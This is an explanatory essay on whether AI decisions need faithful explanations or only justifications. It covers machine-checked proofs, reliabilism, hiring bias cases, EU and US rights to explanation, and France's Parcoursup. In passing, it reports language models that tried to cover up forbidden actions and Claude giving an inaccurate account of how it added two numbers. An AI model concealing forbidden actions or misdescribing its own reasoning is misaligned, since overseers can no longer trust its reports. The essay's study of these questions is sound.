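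Someone still has to check that the Lean code states the right theorem. According to the Xena blog, of 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a lesser result from the same paper, and OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. The blog also mentions a bug in Lean itself, of a kind that can make it accept a false proof, and recommends further tests when an AI wrote the code.

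People also take responsibility for assessing AI proofs. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026), which covers 23 documents, asked reviewers to state what they had checked, any conflicts of interest, any substantial help from AI, and what they were still unsure about. It calls an assessment human-accountable when an identifiable person is responsible for the final judgement and has checked enough of the mathematics to make it.

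Many mathematicians want to understand a theorem as well as have a guarantee that it is true. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, call solving problems only a "tool and proxy" for the primary goal of understanding. They warn that producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster could destroy the conditions that new ideas depend on.

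Mathematicians want to understand why a theorem is true and where else its methods might work, not how the AI works. They might not learn either of these things from a complete trace of the network's computation. They could learn them from a clear proof that a mathematician wrote afterwards, even if it had nothing in common with the AI's search.

People can understand a proof before or after a machine checks it. Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that an internal Anthropic model wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, following an account that mathematicians had published in 1995. Experts already understood that argument, and the machine check made it more certain. A new AI proof can be checked before anyone understands it. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, is not worried by this. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”*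 (2026), he agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that what counts as understanding has changed before. His examples include the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof fills thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb.

### Which professions have anything like a proof

Mathematicians can settle an argument with a proof because they agree in advance on what counts as a proof and can check it without waiting to see what happens. Other professions can meet these conditions for parts of a decision.

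| Profession | What a colleague can check | What remains a matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | The code meets a formal specification | Whether the specification describes what users need |
| Structural engineering | The calculated loads are within the legal limits | Whether the assumed loads are realistic |
| Accounting | The entries add up and match the bank statements | Whether the value given to an asset is reasonable |
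| Law | The cited cases exist and support the point | Which case should decide this one |
| Medicine | The dose is within the published guideline | Whether the benefit to this patient is worth the side effects |
| Lending | The applicant's record is correct and the refusal follows the policy | Whether the policy takes too much risk or too little |

Programming comes closest to mathematical proof, because a computer can check some programs against a specification as strictly as Lean checks a proof. Medicine is less like it, since two good doctors can accept the same test results and guideline but disagree about what is best for a patient. In every row, a more precise rule makes the decision easier to check, but people can still argue about the rule itself.

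If the bank's written policy is to refuse anyone with both a low income and recent defaults, the officer can show colleagues the applicant's payslips, the record of defaults and the policy. Colleagues who accept the policy then don't need to look inside the network. But if the policy leaves the case open and the officer refused only because of the network's score, the officer has nothing comparable to show. The best defence would be evidence that the network has been right about similar applicants, and the bank has that evidence only for those it lent to.

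## Does a justification need a true explanation?

Suppose the bank has good evidence that its network is right about applicants like the one the bank refused. An officer who relied only on the score could then defend the refusal without knowing why the network gave the applicant 0.8. Some philosophers think such a defence is enough, while others think nobody can properly justify a decision without a true account of what led to it.

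### A proven record

The case for relying on a record comes from reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that is usually right. Applied to medicine, the argument is:

1. A doctor is justified in believing a result if a reliable process produced it.
2. Researchers can show that a system is reliable by testing it, without knowing how it works.
3. A doctor can therefore be justified in relying on an opaque system.

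*Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) describes computational reliabilism, a view put forward by Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma. In their example, a doctor may trust a chemotherapy dose because the system that calculated it is reliable. Besides a high test score, they require that the output fit what experts know. A program that rated criminality from photographs of faces would fail this requirement even if it did well on a test, because experts do not regard facial structure as a reliable sign of criminality.

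Alex John London reaches a similar conclusion from the duty to prevent harm. A less accurate system leaves more diseases undiagnosed and sends more patients for unnecessary tests. Doctors also use many treatments without knowing why they work. *Justifiability and AI* gives the example of paracetamol, which people have trusted for decades although researchers still do not fully understand how it relieves pain.

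One objection is that a reliable prediction can be a bad basis for action. Zerilli's *Explaining machine learning decisions* describes a system that links asthma with recovery from pneumonia, probably because hospitals treat asthmatics more aggressively. The prediction would be accurate on past records, but a hospital that used it to send asthmatics home would remove the treatment that made it accurate. A reliabilist can reply that the hospital should test the decisions as well as the predictions, by comparing patients treated with and without the system's advice. Such a trial would not require anyone to understand the system, but it could expose patients to a danger that a doctor who knew the reason for the prediction might have noticed beforehand.

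Buijsman objects that people who use an accurate system do not necessarily make accurate decisions. In one study he cites, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with help from an AI. Recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate put in less effort and did worse than those whose AI was 75% accurate. In another study, an AI that was right 86% of the time failed to help people spot deceptive hotel reviews. Their accuracy was 55.5% without the AI and 53.9% with it, because they kept their own answer 72% of the time when the AI disagreed with them. The reliabilist can again answer by testing people and system together. Buijsman accepts that nobody can object to an opaque system on the basis of outcomes if it still produces better decisions than an explainable alternative.

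### Who is to blame for rejecting April?

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason‑Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a good record is often not enough to make someone responsible for a decision. In their example, a personnel manager called Herbert rejects April, a Black woman, because a hiring system recommends it. The system is biased against Black women, but it is accredited, and Herbert reasonably believes that it is fair. Their argument has five steps:

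1. Someone should be responsible for a high-stakes decision, meaning that others can fairly blame or praise them for it.
2. Developers and buyers often cannot foresee a particular output, so a person should make the final decision.
3. People are responsible for an act only if they are in a position to know what they are doing.
4. Without the reasons behind the recommendation, Herbert knows that he is rejecting April but cannot know that he is discriminating against her.
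5. To be responsible for discriminating against her, he therefore needs an explanation of the recommendation.

They support the first step partly by comparing April with the victim of a natural disaster. If nobody is responsible, the two are in the same moral position, even though people built and used the system that harmed April. For the third step, they imagine someone who turns on a light and, through an unforeseeable fault, electrocutes a neighbour. This person is responsible for turning on the light but not for the electrocution. They allow exceptions where little is at stake or where a person would have no time to take over, as in some self-driving cars.

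Baum and colleagues also consider a case where Herbert disagrees with the system's output. He puts April among the top three candidates because of her experience, her grades from Yale and her foreign language, but the system leaves her out. The system may be biased, or its output may reflect the fact that people with her combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Herbert cannot tell which, so either choice would be arbitrary. The system would be pointless if he used it only when its output matched his own judgment.

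Herbert could instead go by track records. Suppose he judges 80% of candidates correctly, the system judges 90% correctly, and their errors are independent. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, the system has about a 69% chance of being right, by the same calculation as for the two models advising Susan, Dave's doctor. It would then be reasonable to follow the system. Baum and colleagues concede this, but reply that the two records may be equally good, in which case the chance is 50%. Track records are also difficult to establish in hiring, because it is hard to tell whether a company picked the best applicant.

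The argument for a true explanation is much stronger for discrimination than for April's merits as a candidate. To settle the disagreement, Herbert needs evidence about whether people like April leave quickly. That evidence would be just as useful if the system had never considered it, so the separate justifying model that Muralidharan and Savulescu propose could supply it. But to find out whether he is discriminating, he needs to know what the system relied on, because a list of other good reasons for rejecting April could hide the bias.

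Even a true explanation may not reveal the discrimination. The system might have used April's university, hobbies and postcode, which together indicate her race. Baum and colleagues expect an alert manager to notice that the university is historically Black and to check how the system rated similar candidates. A manager who did not know that models can discriminate in this way might not notice anything wrong.

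### Do people explain themselves any better?

In 2019 John Zerilli and three colleagues argued in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics hold AI to an unrealistically high standard. In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill reduces their argument to two premises. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers, who often give reasons afterwards that do not match how they decided. The second is that, if this is true, people who accept human decisions have no good reason to demand more transparency from AI. Young (2022) reports a suggestion by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues that people demand it anyway because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

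Hill accepts the first premise for the sake of argument and attacks the second. Human thinking is opaque, but it evolved slowly and works similarly in everyone, so people know roughly what to expect from it. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and pursue different goals. Prejudiced managers tend to be prejudiced in familiar ways, whereas an AI system may discriminate in ways nobody has thought to look for. Hill also mentions the fear that an advanced AI could follow its instructions in a disastrous way that no human decision-maker would choose, such as turning the universe into paper clips.

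Zerilli's later paper suggests a partial reply. Zerilli argues that a short, idealised explanation is often enough to assess a decision, provided it predicts what the system will do. One American tool for rating offenders' risk of reoffending used 137 variables, but researchers could predict its ratings from two, age and the number of previous convictions. If a tool gave someone a high rating for having Hispanic heritage and a sibling convicted over a union picket, knowing this would be enough to challenge the rating without tracing the calculation. Such explanations would also make a system's behaviour more predictable, which is what Hill finds lacking.

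Zerilli rejects the demand for completeness but does not abandon faithfulness altogether, because an explanation that predicts the system's behaviour is at least partly faithful to it. This reply therefore does not show that any plausible reason is enough. Zerilli also assumes that the systems in the paper are too simple to have deceptive motives. That is reasonable for a network that only produces credit scores, but Anthropic has since investigated language models that tried to cover up forbidden actions. Hill's objection is stronger for those models than it was when he made it.

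### Predicting deaths and allocating organs

*Justifiability and AI* argues that an explanation is neither necessary nor sufficient for using an algorithm ethically. One of its two main cases is a neural network that uses health records to predict whether a patient will die within 3 to 12 months. Explaining the prediction to a patient would not settle whether the doctor should reveal it, since the news could disrupt the rest of the patient's life. The other case is an algorithm that decides who gets a limited number of donated organs. Explaining the algorithm's calculations would not settle the main question, which is whether the resulting distribution is morally acceptable.

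The claim about sufficiency is convincing. The paper strengthens it with a hypothetical organ-allocation algorithm that is simple and otherwise fair, but reduces a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car. Anyone could understand this algorithm, and understanding it would make people trust it less.

The claim that explanations are unnecessary is harder to defend, even with the paper's own examples. In one, the first 50 places in a queue for kidneys go to white patients in their fifties, all in poor health, and the next 50 go to Black patients in their twenties, all in good health. Tom, who is Black, is 57th. His place seems impossible to justify, but according to the paper it might be defensible if coin tosses had decided the order. That defence works only if someone really tossed the coins. If the hospital had ranked patients by race, it could not justify the queue by pointing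 out that chance could have produced the same order.

In another example, a hospital treats the sickest patients first during a flu outbreak and turns away Black patients four times as often as white ones. The white patients may be sicker, or the hospital's measure may miss illness in Black patients. According to the paper, whether the policy remains acceptable may depend on which is true. One could reply that the hospital can find out by examining the patients it turned away, without looking inside any model. That is a good reply to people who insist on tracing a network's calculations, but the hospital would still need a true explanation of how the difference arose.

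The paper also compares justification with an appeal, in which a higher court assesses the trial judge's stated reasons and ignores any hidden motives. This comparison has the same limit as Górski's, and the paper accepts that a bribe would matter. Critics of opaque systems can argue that a hidden racial bias matters for the same reason.

### A hiring filter by address

If a justification need not match the real causes of a decision, the decision-maker can choose which reasons to give. In an example from Tajouri and colleagues, a company automatically rejects applicants who live outside one affluent neighbourhood. It says it prefers to hire people who live nearby, to support the local economy and strengthen ties with the community. But the filter's real purpose may be to keep out people from poorer or more ethnically diverse areas.

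The argument against such justifications is that people use them to decide whether to accept a decision, and a company with bad motives can give the same attractive reasons as one with good motives. If the reasons need not be the real ones, an applicant learns little from them about which kind of company she is dealing with.

Someone could object that supporting the local economy is either a good reason for the filter or not, whatever the managers were thinking. Tajouri and colleagues themselves allow a company to justify a system by a norm that played no part in its design. The objection has some force, because outsiders can test a stated reason without knowing the managers' motives. If the filter accepts people who live four kilometres away in the affluent area and rejects people who live one kilometre away in a poorer one, it does not favour people who live nearby, so the company's justification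 fails.

The test cannot expose a motive when the stated reason fits every case. If all the nearby homes are in the affluent neighbourhood, a company that cares about the local economy and one that wants to exclude minorities could use the same filter. Local hiring might still be a reasonable policy, but the second company would be deceiving its applicants about why it adopted the policy, and they would have a legitimate complaint. A false account does less harm when people can check the conclusion, as they could when Claude misdescribed how it had added 36 and 59.

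Appeals to authority also make it hard for people to check a decision. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, the review written for DARPA's programme, warns that such appeals can persuade people without informing them. Tajouri and colleagues imagine a lender that cites financial experts, who say that people with more than two recent defaults are highly likely to default again. The applicant replies that a short illness caused hers and that she has paid on time since. She cannot tell from the experts' opinion alone whether their rule was meant for cases like hers. To answer her, the lender has to say why past defaults predict future ones and whether that reason applies to her.

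### Explaining the decision without the model

Buijsman proposes a way to keep opaque systems and still give true explanations. His argument from outcomes is that institutions make better decisions over time if people can find and correct mistakes. Someone who disputes the reasoning behind a decision, and not just the data, must first know what the reasoning was. His argument from procedure is that people are entitled to present their case, plan their lives and hold decision-makers to account, even if this does not improve the results. For both purposes, what people need is an explanation of the final decision. An institution can provide one if a person reaches the decision on grounds that do not include the AI's output. Buijsman gives three examples:

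| Setting | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection | Suggests possible diagnoses and further tests | Diagnose the patient from the test results |
| Health insurance | Approves claims that score above a threshold | Decide all other claims without the AI's help |
| Breast cancer screening | Checks every scan separately from the radiologist | A radiologist checks every scan, and the patient has more tests if either the radiologist or the AI flags it |

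The insurance example shows a weakness in this proposal. Suppose that 10% of claims from each of two groups are invalid. The AI automatically pays 90% of one group's claims but only 50% of the other's, and is no better than chance at picking out the invalid ones. Staff review the rest, rejecting every invalid claim and no valid ones. The insurer therefore rejects 1% of the first group's claims and 5% of the second's. Every rejection is correct, and an employee can explain it truthfully, but the second group's claims are rejected five times as often even though both groups have the same rate of invalid claims.

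Buijsman could answer that the insurer should compare how often the AI pays claims from different groups. His account requires regular checks of the automatic payments, and the insurer would have to use these checks to look for differences between groups as well as mistaken payments. The insurer could do this without examining the model's inner workings, but it would have to explain truthfully both how it selects claims for review and why it rejects them.

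### Correct, fair and answerable

Much of this disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: whether the bank's refusal was correct, whether it was fair, and whether anyone can answer for it. A correct refusal may still be unfair, and there may be no one who can answer for it even if it is both correct and fair.

The bank does not need a faithful explanation of the network to show that the refusal was correct. The officer can check whether the applicant could afford the instalments, or the bank can show that its decisions on similar cases turned out well. An explanation may help the officer find an error in the file, but the evidence of the error is in the file, not in the network. This answer would change if a trial showed that people given faithful explanations corrected mistakes missed by people who had only the file and the system's track record. Buijsman admits that people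 given attributions or counterfactuals have shown little or no improvement. He blames current methods, which he thinks fail to make the systems understandable.

Fairness does require a true account of the procedure, because whether a procedure is fair depends on what actually happened. The bank needs to know whether it applied the same rule to everyone and whether race affected the result. It can often find out by comparing outcomes between groups, or by changing one fact in an application and running the network again, so it needs true answers to these narrow questions rather than a complete explanation. Researchers could test whether this is enough by planting biases in several networks and having two teams look for them. One team would see only the applications, scores and decisions, while the other could also examine the networks' internals. If the second team found many more of the biases,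 fairness would require a fuller explanation than outside checks can give.

To be answerable for a refusal, the officer must be truthful about their own reasons. "I followed the score because it has been right about similar applicants" may be a true explanation of the refusal, even if nobody can explain the score. "I refused you because you could not afford the loan" is a rationalisation if the officer never looked at the applicant's finances. The more the officer relied on the score, the more they must know about the network that produced it. An officer who assessed the case independently need not know anything about the network, but one who followed the score against their own judgement must at least be able to find out whether the score depended on something indefensible, such as race.

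That last requirement assumes that a faithful explanation would help the officer notice the problem. Researchers could test this by planting a racial bias in some of the recommendations they give recruiters. Some recruiters would see a faithful explanation, some a plausible but false one, and some only the results of an audit. If those with the faithful explanation were no better at noticing the bias and overruling the biased recommendations, an explanation would not put someone like Herbert in a position to know what he was doing. Baum and colleagues' case for giving him one would then be much weaker, and companies would need another way to make someone responsible, such as making the people who approve a system accountable for checking it.

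## Whether the law asks for explanation or justification

A bank that refuses someone a loan usually has a legal duty to tell her something about why. Lawyers often call this "giving reasons", a phrase that covers both explanation and justification. The applicable law and how courts read it determine which of the two she can demand.

### What legal reasons are for

*Lost in Translation* (Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren, 2023) sorts the purposes of legal reasons by who benefits. For the person affected, being given reasons is a sign of respect, because it treats her as someone who can judge an argument. It also helps her challenge the decision, since she learns what counted against her and can work out whether an appeal is worthwhile. For the decision-maker, having to write down reasons slows the decision and exposes weak arguments, so a judge who cannot write a convincing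 opinion for one result may choose another. For the wider system, reasons make decision-makers accountable, make people more willing to accept decisions, and show lawyers and lower courts how to treat similar cases.

Reasons can guide other cases only because they are general. The legal theorist Frederick Schauer argued in 1995 that someone who gives a reason typically invokes a "rule, principle, standard, norm, or maxim broader than the decision itself". If the bank tells the applicant that it refused her because she has both a low income and recent defaults, it implies that it would refuse anyone else with both. If it lends to such a person next week, it must point to a relevant difference or admit it was inconsistent. Her SHAP shares of 0.3 each don't commit the bank to treating other applicants the same way, since they only divide up her own score.

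Juries are an exception because they usually give no reasons. They decide a single case without setting a rule for others, and jurors may agree on a verdict for different reasons. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues infer that the law can do without reasons when something else restrains decision-makers, such as long deliberation and the need for a unanimous verdict. They see the duty to give reasons mainly as a way to discipline human judgement.

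They conclude that XAI tools serve few of these purposes. Explaining a network's output does not make the network more careful. It is doubtful whether a machine can show anyone respect. An applicant would need an expert to interpret most attributions. The tools can make people trust a system, whether or not it deserves their trust. The bank also chooses which explanation to send, and it has an interest in choosing the one hardest to dispute.

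This argument is convincing about the network but less convincing about the people who build and use it. A bank that has to give its reasons may drop an input it would be embarrassed to mention. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues allow for some effect on developers and other staff, but they want evidence of it. Their point about experts applies to a chart of SHAP values, but hardly to the sentence "You would have got the loan without the recent defaults."

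### The provisions

Public bodies have the broadest duties. Under EU law, an authority must set out the decisive facts and legal considerations. American courts expect an agency to show the factual and legal basis for its decision, the alternatives it considered and why it rejected them. These duties require justification, since the legal basis makes the decision permissible. Private companies have no general duty of this kind, so the loan applicant depends on specific laws about data, credit and AI.

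| Law | When it covers a refused loan | What the applicant can demand | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Articles 15 and 22 | The decision is "based solely on automated processing" | "meaningful information about the logic involved" | Since May 2018 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data | A "clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment | Since 20 November 2026 |
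| AI Act, Article 86 | A lender relies on a high-risk AI system, and no other EU law gives the right | "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the decision's main elements | Since 2 August 2026 or from 2 December 2027 (unclear) |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | A lender refuses credit | A statement of specific reasons | Since the 1970s |

The GDPR also lets people express their view of an automated decision, contest it and have a human intervene. These rights apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which appears to exempt a bank whose loan officer approves each score. The EU Court of Justice narrowed this exemption in its December 2023 SCHUFA ruling on a German credit agency. As Górski explains, an agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

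The Consumer Credit Directive entitles a loan applicant to an explanation even when automated processing is only part of the credit assessment. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the processing, as well as its significance and effects on the decision. The applicant can also give her own view and ask for a review. A directive takes effect through national laws, so the exact wording she can rely on depends on where she lives.

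The right to explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that people make based on an AI system's output, but it applies only where other EU law does not already provide that right. Górski concludes that the Consumer Credit Directive applies instead for credit scoring. Article 86 could still matter to someone turned down by an employer or a public agency.

The date on which Article 86 applies is less clear. According to the National Law Review, the amendment known as the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for many high-risk uses, including credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* says the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it seems to have kept its original date. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying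 them are in one of the postponed sections, so a company could argue that the right has no effect until December 2027. The loan applicant can rely on the other two European laws in the meantime, because they already apply.

American law requires less detail. Under Regulation B, the federal rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must state its principal reasons, and cannot say only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary requires the lender to name the factors it actually used, even if the applicant cannot see what they have to do with creditworthiness. The lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It must therefore explain the refusal briefly and truthfully, but need not justify it.

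### A phone contract for ten euros a month

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a case in which a mobile phone company refused a customer, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The company relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, which had found her not creditworthy. When she asked for the logic behind the assessment, the agency gave her a score and said that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. But the score indicated very good credit, so it could not explain why the phone company had refused her.

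An expert appointed by a court in Vienna thought that CK should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. In the expert's view, the agency would also have to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required.

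The Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, and a company cannot use its system's complexity as an excuse. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is a form of counterfactual explanation.

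The words "actually applied" require a faithful explanation. A plausible account of how lenders usually think would not be enough, and neither would the score that CK received. However, the ruling does not entitle her to everything on the expert's list. If the agency believes that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see. Austria had a rule that generally denied access where it would reveal a trade secret, and the judges held that the rule was incompatible with the GDPR. CK may therefore have to rely on someone else to check part of the explanation, but the agency cannot decide alone what to withhold.

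The judges based the right on its purpose, since people cannot effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons that led to it. But they did not require the agency or the phone company to show that refusing CK a €10 contract was reasonable.

### How broadly to read the right

Before this ruling, some scholars held that the GDPR gave people only a limited right to be informed about a system, and some courts also read it narrowly. In a 2023 judgment cited by Górski, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal required a company to disclose only the overall weights of its factors, not their effect in a particular case. An Austrian federal court took a similar position. In SCHUFA, the Advocate General, who advises the Court of Justice, wanted people to get both the overall weights and the reasons for their own result. The narrow reading is hard to maintain after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*,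 because CK could not learn from overall weights alone how the agency reached her result.

Górski argues that the right to an explanation should include a legal justification. He discusses SCHUFA but not the 2025 ruling. He notes that the Consumer Credit Directive refers to the "significance" and "effects" of automated processing as well as its logic, and infers that the explanation must cover more than the algorithm. He also cites guidelines endorsed by the European Data Protection Board, under which a company should tell people why it considers certain kinds of data pertinent and why a profile is relevant to the decision. Berlin's data protection authority has gone further and required a justification for an automated decision.

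The guidelines are his best evidence, because to tell the applicant why income is pertinent, the bank has to defend its use of income, which is part of a justification. The argument from the directive is weaker, because the significance and effects of the processing are most naturally read as facts about how much the score influenced the decision. Tajouri and colleagues also find no explicit duty to justify decisions in the GDPR and no definition of "explanation" in the AI Act.

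Górski's reading is easier to defend if the bank must give both a justification and a faithful explanation, because legal reasons alone might not describe the procedure the bank actually applied.

European law gives the applicant an explanation partly so that she can later demand a justification from the bank. Article 18(3) of the directive allows lenders to use only relevant financial information that is "necessary and proportionate" to the loan. If the explanation reveals that the network used her postcode, she can object, and the bank must show that a postcode meets this standard.

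In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted a justification without a full explanation. It upheld a sentence even though the company behind COMPAS had kept secret how its reoffending score was calculated. Górski notes that the sentence had a separate rationale. The defendant could challenge that rationale, but he could not find out whether the secret calculation had treated him fairly.

### Five letters to the applicant

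Each reading would require a different letter to the refused loan applicant. The table also includes a letter that would serve all the purposes Wasserman Rozen and colleagues describe.

| Reading | The letter |
|---|---|
| Information about the system | We use an automated system that considers income and recent missed repayments. Overall, it gives them equal weight. We refuse applications that it rates as high-risk. |
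| US law | The principal reasons for our refusal were your income and your recent missed repayments. |
| *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | Our system used two facts about you: your low income and the two repayments you missed in March. It rates anyone with both as high-risk. With an adequate income, or without the missed repayments, you would have got the loan. |
| Górski | The law requires us to assess your income and expenses. After rent and bills you have €250 a month left, and the instalments would be €230. You missed two smaller payments in March. Our lending policy does not allow a loan with so little room for unexpected costs. |
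| All the purposes of legal reasons | I reviewed your application and had the authority to approve it. We refuse everyone with both a low income and recent missed repayments, because most past borrowers in that position fell behind. I considered a smaller loan, but you could not afford that either. If you disagree, send me your evidence and a colleague will decide again. |

If the missed repayments were someone else's, the letter about the system would not alert the applicant to the mistake, because it does not mention her record. Any of the other letters would, even the American one, though it does not explain how the two facts combined.

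Only Górski's letter lets the applicant check the bank's calculation. She might reply that her rent is about to fall. But if the bank refused her because of the network's score and an employee worked out the €250 afterwards, the letter would be a rationalisation. The bank could solve this by combining Górski's letter with the one based on the European ruling, and stating which facts produced the score and which grounds an employee checked later.

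The last letter helps her most because it comes from a person who could have changed the result and who commits the bank to a general rule. It is also the most expensive, since someone has to review every refusal. The letter is truthful only if that person had the power to approve the loan.

### University places in France

French universities show how hard it is to give such individual replies in large numbers. School leavers apply through a national platform, Parcoursup, which replaced an earlier system in 2018 after France's highest administrative court found no legal basis for using lotteries to choose between equally good candidates for oversubscribed courses.

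According to Tajouri and colleagues, Parcoursup uses a matching method that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Roughly, each course ranks its applicants and offers places from the top of its list. Applicants with several offers give some up, and those places go to the next applicants on the lists. The method is public, and the platform's designers consider Parcoursup fully compliant with French and European law.

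Many rejected applicants still do not find the reasons convincing. One cause is that the matching method takes the universities' rankings as given, so an applicant who understands the matching still does not know why a university ranked her 300th for a course instead of 100th. Some universities rank applicants by hand and others use local algorithms, and the criteria vary even between departments. A 2020 parliamentary report found that applicants thought this variation made the process opaque.

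Appeals have stayed at a similar level for years:

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Appeals to regional education authorities, 2018 | 23,000 |
| Appeals to regional education authorities, 2019 | 25,000 |
| Appeals to regional education authorities, 2023 | 23,400 |
| Requests and appeals to a single department each year | 500 to 1,000 |
| Students who found the platform unfair, 2019 survey | 27% |
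| Respondents who found the experience stressful, 2023 survey | 83% |

These figures show discontent, but they do not measure whether people found the reasons convincing. Applying to university can be stressful under any system, and only about a quarter of the students in the 2019 survey called the platform unfair. An appeal may just mean that someone badly wanted a place. Better evidence comes from interviews and cases in a 2024 book by Annabelle Allouch and Delphine Espagno-Abadie, which Tajouri and colleagues use. Departments often send standard replies because they lack the staff to write individual ones. Parents complain that everyone hides behind the algorithm. One head of a psychology department was uncomfortable about relying on grades instead of motivation, but called it more practical and "more protective for teaching teams".

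Tajouri and colleagues attribute the failure to a mismatch of norms. The ministry defends the system as lawful and technically sound, while many rejected applicants believe that a good student deserves a place on the course of their choice. These applicants rarely dispute that the system is legal, so proving its legality does not answer their objection.

A reasonable test is whether a rejected applicant can tell which rule the university applied and challenge it if it was unlawful. Requiring that every rejected applicant be convinced would be too strict. When a course has more good candidates than places, some of them will be rejected under any rule, and they may not accept even the best reasons.

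Admissions to master's degrees, which run through a separate platform, can fail even that test. According to Allouch and Espagno-Abadie, the regulations forbid universities to select master's students by grades, but the director of one law programme said that this happens in practice. The platform then records rejected applicants' level as "satisfactory" and successful applicants' level as "excellent". A rejected applicant who reads this cannot tell that she was turned down because of her grades, so she does not know that she has grounds for an appeal.
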